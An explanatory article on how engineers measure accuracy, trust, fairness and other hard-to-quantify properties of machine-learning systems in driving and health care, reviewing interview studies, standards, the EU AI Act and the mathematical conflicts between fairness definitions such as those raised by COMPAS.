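# Measuring Trust, Fairness and Other Hard-to-Quantify Properties of Machine-Learning Systems, and Combining Human and Machine Judgement in Driving and Health Care

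## Metrics, properties and two ways of combining judgement

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a program can learn to find pedestrians in images from a car's camera, or tumours in breast X-rays. Before it is used on roads or patients, somebody has to judge how often it is right, how fast it runs, whether it works as well for one group of people as for another, whether its users can understand it and whether they should trust it. Engineers have standard metrics for some of these qualities, but for others they have no agreed measure, or several that conflict. For systems whose mistakes can injure people, some engineers have proposed combining human and machine judgement, which can mean two quite different things.

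### Functional and non-functional properties

A functional requirement states what a system must be able to do. A non-functional requirement names a quality that people want the system to have, such as safety or reliability, according to SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers (*Non-Functional Requirements (glossary)*, 2025). For example, a pedestrian detector's function is to mark the people in each camera frame, and doing so within a tenth of a second is a non-functional property. A cancer-screening tool's function is to mark suspicious areas on a scan, and doing so equally well for patients of every ethnic group is a non-functional property.

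Whether a requirement counts as functional or non-functional can depend on how it is worded. Glinz's *On Non-Functional Requirements*, a 2007 survey of the competing definitions, gives the example of a customer database. A requirement that the system prevent unauthorised access is non-functional by every definition he collected. Reworded to require that the database admit only users with a valid name and password, it becomes functional, although the concern is still security.

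Accuracy is also hard to classify as functional or non-functional. Machine-learning engineers often list it among the non-functional properties, while ISO/IEC's draft international standard, *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), puts correctness under functional suitability. A note in the draft says that machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances, so their makers need to measure correctness and incorrectness with care. That is a good reason to treat accuracy as a quality. Whereas a payroll program that adds up wages incorrectly has a bug, a pedestrian detector will miss some pedestrians even when it works as designed, so it is useful to measure how many it misses.

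Speed and capacity are easy to measure because everyone agrees to express them in time, volume, and volume per unit of time. Glinz also wrote that no other quality has such generally agreed measures, and that the people concerned must first agree on how to measure it. This difficulty arises throughout the subject, although accuracy in machine learning comes closest to being an exception.

### Counting errors

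Suppose a tool reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which contain a cancer. Each scan either has a cancer or does not, and the tool either flags it or clears it, so there are four possible outcomes. The tool flags 90% of the scans with cancer and clears 95% of the scans without.

| | Cancer present | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 90 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) | 585 |
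| Tool clears the scan | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The usual metrics are all ratios of these counts. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) list most of them in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, but not specificity, which medicine also needs.

- Recall is the share of true cases that the tool finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100 = 90%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
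- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the tool clears: TN / (TN + FP) = 9,405 / 9,900 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real: TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 585, or about 15%.
- Accuracy is the share of all calls that are correct: (TP + TN) / 10,000, or about 95%.
- F1 merges precision and recall into one figure: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.26.

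F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. If they are 15% and 90%, F1 is about 26%, whereas their ordinary average is about 53%.

A precision of 15% looks like a mistake at first. The tool is right about 95% of healthy people, and yet about five out of six people it flags are healthy. The cause is the base rate, the share of the population that really has the disease. Only 1% of these scans contain a cancer, so 5% of the huge healthy group (495 people) swamps 90% of the tiny sick group (90 people). Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *s* for specificity, and the relation is

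precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

In a clinic where 1,000 of the 10,000 scans contain a cancer, the same tool would produce 900 true positives and 450 false ones. Its precision would rise to 67%, although the software is unchanged. Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary practice, because collecting enough of them would otherwise take a very long time. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for makers of software that marks suspect areas on medical images, warns that precision (called "positive predictive value" in medicine) is biased when measured on such an enriched set.

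Accuracy can mislead even more. A tool that clears every scan would be 99% accurate on the original 10,000, four percentage points better than the real tool, but would find no cancers. A tool that flags every scan would have perfect recall and a precision of 1%.

Nobody should therefore rely on a single figure, but even all of them together do not settle which error is worse. Many tools produce a score for each scan, and their makers choose the cut-off above which the tool raises a flag. Suppose they raise the cut-off, so that recall falls to 80% and specificity rises to 98%. False alarms drop from 495 to 198, precision rises to 29%, accuracy to 98% and F1 to 0.42. The stricter setting is better on every listed measure except recall, but it misses 20 cancers instead of 10. These measures cannot settle whether sparing 297 healthy people a worrying letter and a second examination is worth missing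 ten more cancers. Specialists often draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible cut-off. The curve shows the available trade-offs, but somebody still has to choose one.

The consequences of the two kinds of error are just as unequal in driving. A pedestrian detector's false negative may lead the car to hit someone, while a false positive makes it brake hard for a shadow, which is usually a nuisance and occasionally a danger to the car behind. Vonderhaar and colleagues object to accuracy, precision and recall because these metrics do not capture how much a wrong decision matters. A companion to the American guidance, the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), recommends that manufacturers describe the effects of false positives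 and false negatives on the patient separately, in words. Assessing these errors therefore involves human judgement about harm, even before trust or fairness is considered.

These are still good metrics. Two teams that run the same tool on the same scans with the same cut-off will get the same numbers, because every scan has a correct answer that both teams accept, and they then only have to count the results.

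The FDA calls the accepted answer the reference standard (engineers tend to say "ground truth") and lists several sources for it: a biopsy, a laboratory test, a follow-up examination, or the opinion of clinicians who review the case. Each source can introduce errors. If doctors never follow up the patients they first judged healthy, some missed cancers will be recorded as true negatives. If analysts keep only the patients who had a biopsy, they are studying an unusual group. When several clinicians set the answer, they will sometimes disagree, and the manufacturer must explain how it combined their views. There must also be a rule for what counts as a hit, such as how far a mark has to overlap the tumour. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators align their rules, asks in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) for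 reference standards that rest on broad consensus "where available". That qualification is fair, because even for cancer the agreed answer depends partly on human judgement, though it is good enough for counting a system's hits and misses.

### Constructs, stand-ins and validity

Other qualities cannot be observed directly, so researchers infer them from observable stand-ins. Social scientists, who have long had to measure things like intelligence and political ideology, call such an abstract quality a construct. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) introduces the idea with a simple example from physics. Temperature, the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a substance, is the construct, and the readings of two thermometers are the stand-ins.

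Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computer systems. They start with an easier case, a person's height. Each reading equals the true height plus some error, and if the ruler is unbiased, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Even here, someone has to decide whether shoes count and how to measure a person who uses a wheelchair. Socioeconomic status is harder to measure, because the obvious proxy, income, would greatly understate the status of an artist with a small income and a large fortune.

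Their most telling example is from health care. American hospitals use software to pick out the patients who would gain most from extra care, and many of these programs use a patient's past costs as a stand-in for the patient's needs. If two people are equally ill but one has poorer access to doctors, that person runs up smaller bills and the software scores them as less needy. Collecting more billing data would make the cost figure more exact but would not improve the estimate of need.

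Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture, whereas reliability is whether it gives the same result when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is not a yes-or-no property, and they break it into several kinds of evidence. A measure should cover the whole construct and nothing else (content validity). Cost fails this test as a measure of health need because it also reflects access to care. A measure should also agree with other sound measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and not vary with things it should be independent of (discriminant validity). Finally, it should predict the outcomes the construct is expected to predict, as a measure of health need should predict later health (predictive validity). Measures can agree because they share a flaw, however. For example, two scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend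 may match closely because both count arrests instead of crimes.

Trust, fairness and explainability lack a reference standard. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating systems that generate text and images, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted labels to check a measurement against. Researchers have to infer trust from what people answer or do. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may confuse a patient, so researchers have to specify whose understanding an explainability score measures. Fairness is even harder to measure because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", and the competing fairness formulas express different ideas of what people owe one another.

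Wallach and colleagues therefore want evaluators to write down a definition before they build any instrument. If two teams report different fairness scores for the same screening tool, one of them may have miscounted, which a statistician can sort out. But they may also mean different things by "fair", and better counting won't resolve that disagreement. When the definitions are written down, patients and doctors can join the argument about meaning without reading the code. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) starts from the same problem, that broad concepts have several reasonable definitions and it is often unclear which one to measure.

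### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The word "trust" can also mislead, because it is used for a state of mind, a quality of the machine and a way of behaving. Trust proper is an attitude. Vonderhaar and colleagues describe it as a user's willingness to accept a system's decision and act on it despite uncertainty, which means accepting some vulnerability. Trustworthiness is whatever in the system would justify that attitude, such as a low error rate or steady performance in bad weather. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two and treats trustworthiness as something that assessors establish objectively, against suitable standards. Reliance is whether a person actually follows the system's output.

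Trust and reliance often differ. A radiologist may distrust a screening tool but follow it because overruling it means writing an extra report. A driver may trust a car's steering software completely but keep both hands on the wheel because the law requires it. Someone who measured only reliance would misjudge how much each of them trusts the system. Either person's trust may also be out of line with the system's real abilities, which Chance and colleagues note can have serious consequences. A questionnaire on attitudes, a log of accepted suggestions and a count of errors measure three different things, so a result for one does not establish the others.

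### Judging a system and deciding with it

Combined assessment means judging a system with both automatic scores and human raters. In *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues propose a catalogue of checks and illustrate it with software that outlines tumours in MRI scans. A computer can run some of the checks, such as looking for signs that the model has memorised its training examples. Others need a person, for example to check whether the data is labelled correctly. In driving, a manufacturer could compute a pedestrian detector's recall on recorded footage, then have safety engineers watch every miss and rate how dangerous it would have been, which recall does not measure.

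In a combined decision, a person and a machine both contribute to one diagnosis or one driving action. A radiologist examines a scan, looks at the marks the software has put on it, and decides whether to call the patient back. In a car, the software may drive until its confidence drops below a set level and then hand control to the driver. Vonderhaar and colleagues point out that the software's delay and the driver's reaction time may together be long enough for a crash.

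Either way of combining judgement can be used without the other. Human raters can help to assess a driverless car, and a purely automatic count can measure the performance of a doctor and a machine working as a pair.

The two are easy to confuse in clinical trials. In a typical design from the FDA guidance, a group of clinicians reads a set of scans without the software and, in a separate session, reads the same scans with it. At least four weeks should pass between the sessions so that the readers forget what they saw. The investigators then compare both sets of readings with the reference standard. FDA reviewers treat this as separate from testing the software on its own, and IMDRF likewise wants regulators and manufacturers to assess the performance of "the human-AI team" and not just the device in isolation.

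A trial that compares doctors with and without a machine assesses a combined decision, but it need not involve combined assessment. The doctors use their judgement, but they are part of what is being tested, and nobody asks them to rate the software. The distinction matters because *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah and Horkoff, 2021), which reports the proposal to combine judgement from interviews with engineers, supports it with a quotation about this kind of trial. If the doctors with the software find more cancers, that is a reason to let doctors and software read scans together. It would take separate evidence to show whether the hospital would have learned anything about the software from a panel of human raters that it did not learn from the error counts.

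## What engineers, reviews and standards say can be measured

The proposal to combine human and machine judgement came from a study in which researchers asked engineers what they could and could not measure. Between December 2020 and February 2021, Habibullah and Horkoff, who study software engineering in Gothenburg, interviewed ten practitioners by video call for about half an hour each. Six worked in Sweden and the others in Canada, Norway and Israel. Two came from health care and one from the car industry, and the rest worked in areas such as email, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The researchers found them through colleagues, industry events and recommendations from people they approached. Some did not know the term "non-functional requirement", so the researchers showed them a hierarchy of software qualities from the 1970s, which may have influenced their answers.

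All ten interviewees said that they measured such properties or needed to. A research leader in Canada said that engineers can quantify properties such as accuracy, repeatability and consistency of execution. The measures of accuracy this interviewee named were F1 and root mean square error, which gives the typical size of the error when a system predicts a number instead of a category. The same interviewee called usability, adaptability and flexibility "tricky" because they could not be quantified. A data scientist said much the same of usability, adding that engineers sometimes have to invent a measure for it. Another data scientist, who worked with hospitals, assessed usability by interviewing users. The safety expert from the car industry tested systems and decided from the results whether they were safe, but said of machine learning, "I am not aware of any possible measure yet".

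Habibullah and Horkoff's summary lists fairness and explainability among the properties that are difficult to measure. However, none of the quotations in their results on measurement concerns either one, and only two of the ten interviewees mentioned fairness. Researchers have many formulas for fairness, and the difficulty is that a system usually cannot satisfy all of them at once. The summary instead gives the impression that fairness, like usability, cannot be quantified.

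### The survey

Habibullah and Horkoff, joined by Gregory Gay, followed the interviews with an online survey and published both together in 2023. They sent the survey to their contacts and posted it in social media groups. Forty-two people answered at least part of it between September 2021 and April 2022, and the team analysed up to 30 responses to each question. Half of these 30 people worked in Sweden, and 14 were researchers.

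Respondents to the survey rated the importance of 25 properties, then said whether they agreed with some general statements. They were not asked which properties they find measurable.

| Statement about machine-learning systems | Agreed | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of these properties depend on the context | 25 | 27 |
| One measurement can depend on a property of another part of the system | 22 | 26 |
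| Customers' lack of awareness of these properties is a challenge | 20 | 26 |
| Missing baselines for measurement are a challenge | 19 | 25 |
| Uncertainty makes these properties hard to identify, define and measure | 18 | 27 |
| Engineers' lack of awareness of these properties is a challenge | 16 | 26 |

A baseline is a known level to compare a result with. An explainability score of 7 means little if nobody knows what an ordinary system scores. Nineteen people out of 25 is 76%, but the sample is so small that, even if it were random, the share among all such engineers could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 88%. The sample was not random. People also tend to agree with statements put to them, and most of these statements said that a problem existed. The answers to another question were more positive. About a quarter of respondents said they never had trouble defining these properties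 for machine learning, and another 41% said they had trouble in fewer than half of their projects.

The definitions the researchers gave respondents are more informative than the percentages. They defined accuracy as the number of correct predictions out of all predictions, but fairness only as a system's ability to operate "in a fair and unbiased manner", which doesn't specify what to count. They took their definition of trust from computer security, where a trusted system is one that people rely on to enforce a security policy. A respondent who took this definition literally was therefore not rating a driver's or a patient's willingness to depend on a machine. The article later lists trust among the properties that are difficult to measure, without specifying which of these two meanings applies.

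Respondents also differed in how they rated importance. On a scale from 1 to 5, those from industry gave accuracy an average of 4.7 and fairness 3.1, while those who worked in both industry and universities gave fairness 4.4. Each group had fewer than a dozen people, so two or three of them could account for much of the gap.

Ten interviews can show what kinds of difficulty exist, but not how common they are. In these interviews, experienced people, including one who works on car safety, lacked measures for qualities they care about. Measures may exist that they did not know about. The fieldwork also ended in April 2022, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, so it provides little evidence about how engineers assess those chatbots.

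### From "can" to "should"

In 2021, Habibullah and Horkoff wrote that measurement in safety-critical cases "can be done" by combining human and machine judgement and adding a statistical analysis. In their 2023 article, they changed this to a recommendation that "both human and machine judgement should be used". They gave autonomous driving and e-health as examples of where it applies.

The same quotation follows both versions. In it, an interviewee who led a section at a medical organisation in Sweden describes how to run a clinical trial. Investigators compare results "with or without machine or with a doctor's judgement with machine", then test whether the difference is statistically significant.

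The data the researchers collected between the two articles do not explain the stronger wording. The survey contained no question about combining human and machine judgement. The quotations from the car-industry interviewee do not support the mention of autonomous driving either, because they cover testing and a tool for tracing safety requirements, but not human raters.

Habibullah (2025) returned to the milder form in a doctoral thesis, *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*. In the summary chapter, Habibullah wrote again that measurement "can be done" this way, and gave precision, recall and F1 as examples of the statistical analysis. The thesis also includes the 2023 article, so it contains support for both versions.

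One competent interviewee's account of how a trial works is enough to establish that human raters can be added to automatic scores. It is no evidence that they should be, because that would require showing that adding them is better than the alternatives, such as using automatic scores alone.

The quotation also fits the recommendation badly, because such a trial tests a combined decision and would not produce a score for explainability or fairness, the properties that supposedly need human judgement. Perhaps the interviewee meant that the machine's judgement is checked against the doctor's. A human would then be part of the assessment, but as the source of the correct answers, much as in any test where specialists label the scans.

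The interviews contain better support for combined assessment, though the researchers did not use it for that purpose. One interviewee computed F1 scores, and another asked hospital users what they thought of the system. A team that did both would measure accuracy with automatic scores and usability by asking users, which seems sensible. The interviewers did not ask whether this would lead to better decisions about which systems are safe to use.

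### Engineers who build driving systems

Habibullah's thesis also reports a later set of interviews that covers driving in more detail. Between December 2021 and April 2022, he and his colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five automotive companies. They discussed perception software, the part of a driving system that recognises lanes, vehicles and people from sensor data.

These engineers found it hard to write complete and precise requirements in advance. They relied instead on scenarios, including rare ones, and on descriptions of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work (dry motorways by day, for example). For a single function, they told the researchers that performance, accuracy and suitability mattered. For the whole system, they added comfort, integrity, trust, reliability, robustness and explainability. The qualities that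 are hardest to measure therefore came up mostly when the engineers discussed the complete car.

Companies also had no common metric for how much variety a set of driving footage contains, and the people who labelled the footage did so inconsistently, often without proper guidelines. Inconsistent labels also affect measured accuracy. If one annotator outlines a cyclist tightly and another includes the shadow, the same detection can count as a hit against the first outline and a miss against the second.

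*A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) proposes a five-step procedure.

1. Select the properties that matter for the system and rank them.
2. Define each one for this system, and say which part it applies to: the training data, the training process, the model, its results or the whole.
3. Look for conflicts between properties and settle them.
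4. List the measurements for each property, with their equations.
5. Write each individual requirement on a standard form, with a target.

The second step deals with a source of confusion. Engineers often use "performance" to mean accuracy when they describe a model, but speed when they describe ordinary code. An example of the third step is a car that combines several models to make safer decisions but reacts more slowly as a result.

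The fourth step should supply the measures, but the published framework's sample list has only two. They are the F-score for accuracy and mean time between failures for reliability, which is a system's running time divided by the number of failures. Safety and explainability are both in the list of properties that engineers can define for various parts of a car, but the sample gives no measure for either. The researchers left a full catalogue for future work.

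A requirement that sets an exact target for an ordinary metric can still be impossible to test. To show how to fill in the form, Habibullah and colleagues wrote a sample requirement that a lane-detection model reach an F-score of 99.99999%. That score allows roughly one error for every five million correctly detected markings. To check it, a company would need many millions of labelled markings, and its annotators would have to make fewer mistakes than the model.

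Five practitioners, three of them from the car industry, gave their opinions of the framework in interviews of about an hour in autumn 2023. All five thought engineers needed such a framework. Three said some properties might be too difficult to measure or not critical enough to be worth measuring, and three said filling in the form for every requirement would take too long. The researchers presented the framework for comment but did not have anyone try it on a project, so its effect on the quality of a finished system is unknown.

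### Inventing a measure for maintainability

The thesis also contains an attempt to supply a missing measure. Maintainability is how easily engineers can correct or change a system, and the usual stand-ins for it were designed for ordinary code. One of these is coupling, which counts how many other pieces of code a given piece depends on. Machine-learning systems also depend on data files and trained models, which the traditional count leaves out. Habibullah therefore added them:

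CBO_ML(*C*) = Σ I(*C*, *C*ᵢ) + Σ I(*C*, *D*ⱼ)

Here *C* is the code file being measured, *C*ᵢ stands for each code file in the system, and *D*ⱼ stands for each data or model file. I is 1 if *C* depends on the other file and 0 otherwise. A script that depends on three other code files, one dataset and one model would score 5. A high score suggests that a change in one file is likely to cause problems in another.

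A second measure, cohesion, indicates whether the functions in one file belong together. It is the share of all pairs of functions that are connected. Two functions are connected if they use the same variables, open the same data or model files, or call the same routines from a machine-learning library. Four functions make six pairs, so if three pairs are connected, the score is 0.5.

Habibullah ran both measures on ten popular open-source projects. The measures are easy to automate, and anyone who runs the same program on the same code will get the same number. Whether that number captures maintainability is a question of validity. He hypothesised that the new cohesion score is more accurate than the old one. A direct test would be whether engineers need less time to repair the projects that score well.

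A modest amount of work can turn a vague quality into a repeatable number, so "not quantifiable" is a poor description of most of the difficult properties. Finding something to count is often fairly easy, but it is much harder to show that the count reflects what people care about.

### What researchers have studied

The published research covers different topics from the interviews. *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, by De Martino and Palomba, reviews 130 papers published between 2015 and 2023. It reports 31 distinct non-functional requirements in six classes, although its table of them has 33 rows. One class contains only accuracy, and another, called resiliency, includes privacy and security. The review also lists 26 challenges that engineers face in meeting these requirements. It excludes large language models and other generative systems.

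| Property | Papers out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 104 |
| Robustness | 65 |
| Fairness | 34 |
| Security | 33 |
| Interpretability | 20 |
| Explainability | 15 |
| Reliability | 15 |
| Safety | 14 |
| Privacy | 9 |
| Usability | 2 |
| Ethics | 1 |

Fairness comes third, well ahead of reliability and safety. One of the papers measured bias in models from Kaggle, a website where programmers share them, and compared methods of reducing it, which suggests that fairness can be measured at least partly. The interviewees may not have known this work, or may have found no agreement in it on which measure to use. Usability has only two papers, and trust is not in the list.

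The counts show how much attention each property gets, which is a poor guide to whether it can be measured. They also depend heavily on the search. De Martino and Palomba found only 11 of the 130 papers in their original database search, and most of the others by going through leading conferences and journals by hand. They also excluded papers that only tried to make a model more accurate, unless the paper treated accuracy as a quality of the whole system.

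Habibullah's thesis reports a rougher survey of the literature, with some odd results. He and his colleagues found no papers on retrainability, the ease of training a system again on new data, whereas De Martino and Palomba list 12 that deal with it. For many properties, three researchers each read a sample of 50 search results and judged which were relevant. Their agreement on ethics, measured by the kappa statistic, was −0.03, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It was this low even though they had written criteria and were only deciding whether a paper was about ethics in machine learning. On transparency, kappa was much higher, at 0.70. Anyone who wants human raters to judge a system on such qualities would first have to check that the raters agree.

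### Standards and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 25059 is an international standard that sets out a quality model for AI systems. Its 2022 draft put correctness under functional suitability. According to Habibullah, the standard specifies eight high-level qualities, including maintainability. The published version also includes some qualities that hardly arise for ordinary software, such as intervenability, which is whether an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm.

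A quality model of this kind gives engineers a common vocabulary and a checklist, but it does not specify how high a cancer-screening tool's recall must be. Habibullah and colleagues add that engineers cannot directly apply ISO/IEC 25010, the older model for ordinary software, to machine learning, because the definitions, scope and measurements all differ.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a December 2024 specification on the safety of AI components in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it start from the ways the vehicle could cause harm and derive safety requirements for the AI component and its data. They then assemble test results and other evidence into a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is closer to combined assessment than the clinical trial in the interview is, because automatic scores go into the argument as evidence and people decide whether the evidence is good enough.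 However, these people judge the argument for the system's safety and need not sit in the car and rate how it drives.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers measurement and human judgement in separate articles. Both apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider's instructions for use must give the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article does not specify a metric or an appropriate level, but it requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods.

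Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This oversight of a system in use is closer to a combined decision than to a combined assessment. Neither article requires a panel of human raters to score a system before it goes on sale, and Article 14 gives no measure of whether the oversight works.

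The Act's requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 15 do not apply directly to cars, but the Commission must take their requirements into account when it writes rules on AI for vehicle approval.

### Which properties have a measure

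The engineers, the literature and the standards suggest that the properties fall into three groups. Some have a standard metric, so two teams with the same data and definitions would normally use the same formula. Others have several rival metrics, which can give different results for the same system. A few can be measured only by a person's judgement. Which group a property belongs in is sometimes debatable, and people still have to make some decisions about every property.

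| Property | State of measurement | What assessors can count or ask | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Standard metrics | Precision, recall, F1 | The correct labels, and which errors are worse |
| Speed | Standard metric | Time per image or decision | How fast is fast enough |
| Repeatability | Standard metric | Spread of results over repeated runs | How much variation is tolerable |
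| Reliability | Standard metric | Mean time between failures | What counts as a failure |
| Robustness | Several rival metrics | Loss of accuracy in fog, with noisy data or under attack | Which disturbances to test |
| Maintainability | Several rival metrics | Coupling and cohesion, in old and new versions | Whether the scores reflect real repair work |
| Safety | Several rival metrics | Crashes, injuries, failures in test scenarios | Which hazards to include, and what risk is acceptable |
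| Fairness | Several rival metrics | Differences in error rates or outcomes between groups | Which idea of fairness applies |
| Explainability | Several rival metrics | Users' success in predicting or explaining the output | Who has to understand it, and how well |
| Usability | Several rival metrics | Time and mistakes on a task, users' ratings | Which users and tasks matter |
| Trust | Several rival scales | Answers to questionnaires | Which meaning of trust to measure |
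| Justifiability | Human judgement only | Reviewers' opinions of whether an output is reasonable | Almost everything |
| Ethics | Human judgement only | Reviewers' opinions of whether the system's conduct is acceptable | Almost everything |

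## Mathematical and measurement studies of fairness

Habibullah and Horkoff list fairness among the properties that are hard to measure, but most formulas for it use the same four counts as precision and recall. However, a system can do well on one formula and badly on another, and this is often unavoidable.

The best-known example is COMPAS, a program sold by the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, re-analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from one Florida county and found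 that both claims were correct.

### Rival definitions

Suppose a tool scores every patient in groups A and B for their risk of a disease, and flags those who score above a cut-off. In the formulas below, P(flagged | ill, A) means the share of ill patients in group A whom the tool flags.

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group: P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B).
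- Equal error rates, or "equalised odds", require the same false positive rate, P(flagged | healthy, A) = P(flagged | healthy, B), and the same false negative rate, P(cleared | ill, A) = P(cleared | ill, B).
- Equal precision, or "predictive parity", requires a flag to be correct equally often: P(ill | flagged, A) = P(ill | flagged, B).
- Calibration within groups requires each score to match the real risk in both groups: P(ill | score *s*, A) = P(ill | score *s*, B) = *s*. If the tool gives 100 patients in either group a risk of 30%, about 30 of them should turn out to be ill.
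- Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar people to get similar scores: |score(*x*) − score(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for any two patients *x* and *y*, where *d* is how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision.

Demographic parity suits hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but Chouldechova found it hard to justify for predicting crime. It is just as hard to justify in medicine. If a disease is twice as common in one group, a tool that flags the same share of both groups will miss more sick people in one or wrongly flag more healthy people in the other. Individual fairness avoids groups, but someone has to specify *d*. This is difficult because two patients with identical medical records may be equally healthy, or one of them may never have been able to afford a test.

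Calibration and equal precision are similar but distinct requirements. For a tool that gives only a yes or no, calibration requires equal precision and also requires the people whom the tool clears to be ill equally often in both groups. A tool with many possible scores can be calibrated without having equal precision. If most flagged patients in group A score just above the cut-off and most of those in group B score far above it, the flags will be correct more often in group B, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

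### Deriving the conflict

The dispute over COMPAS follows from a piece of arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, of whom *pN* are ill. A tool with recall *r* finds *rpN* of them. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so for every true positive there are (1 − precision) / precision false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the number of healthy people, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate:

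false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall.

Chouldechova published this identity with recall written as 1 minus the false negative rate. It holds for any yes-or-no tool, so if two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, they must have different false positive rates.

Suppose that a tool for detecting an illness has 80% precision and 80% recall in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A the base rate is 50%, so 500 people are ill. The tool correctly flags 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 healthy people, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B the base rate is 20%, so 200 people are ill. The tool correctly flags 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 healthy people, a false positive rate of 5%, so a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B.

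Engineers can close that gap, but only by opening another.

| What the tool keeps equal | Recall, A and B | Precision, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 5% |
| Recall and false positive rate | 80% and 80% | 80% and 50% | 20% and 20% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 20% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 5% and 5% |

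In the second row, group B gets four times as many false alarms as before, and half of its flags are wrong. In the third row, the tool misses 400 of the 500 ill people in group A. Any two of the three measures can be equal across the groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points this out for recall and precision, in which case the false positive rates differ.

In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and recall for both groups, those base rates would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants, which raised the ratio further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example of the same pattern, with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. At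 every shared cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives. The effect applies to sex as well as race. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), base rates in criminal justice differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They asked for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance: ill people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should healthy people.

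A few lines of algebra show why calibration and balance conflict when base rates differ. Let *x* be the average score of healthy people in a group and *y* the average score of ill people. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the group equals its base rate *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Rearranged, this is (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*), or *p* / (1 − *p*) = *x* / (1 − *y*). Balance means that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means that the tool is certain about everyone and always right.

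### Exceptions and replies

The proof therefore leaves two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. With perfect prediction, neither group has any false positives. With equal base rates, the tool could give everyone the base rate as their score. This would satisfy all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but it would not help a doctor distinguish between patients. More useful scores may also satisfy the conditions, but the proof does not show that any exist.

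Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. If the base rates in the example above were 10% and 11%, the false positive rates would be 2.2% and 2.5%, and few people would object. Approximate fairness is therefore achievable for some diseases and groups, but not for others unless the tool gets much better.

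Whether two rates count as "close" also depends on the formula used to compare them. With base rates of 1% and 2%, the false positive rates would be about 0.2% and 0.4%. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 0.2 percentage points, while dividing them shows that one is twice the other. Both practices are common. Among the fairness metrics that Vonderhaar and colleagues list, statistical parity difference subtracts the shares of two groups that get a favourable result, and disparate impact divides them.

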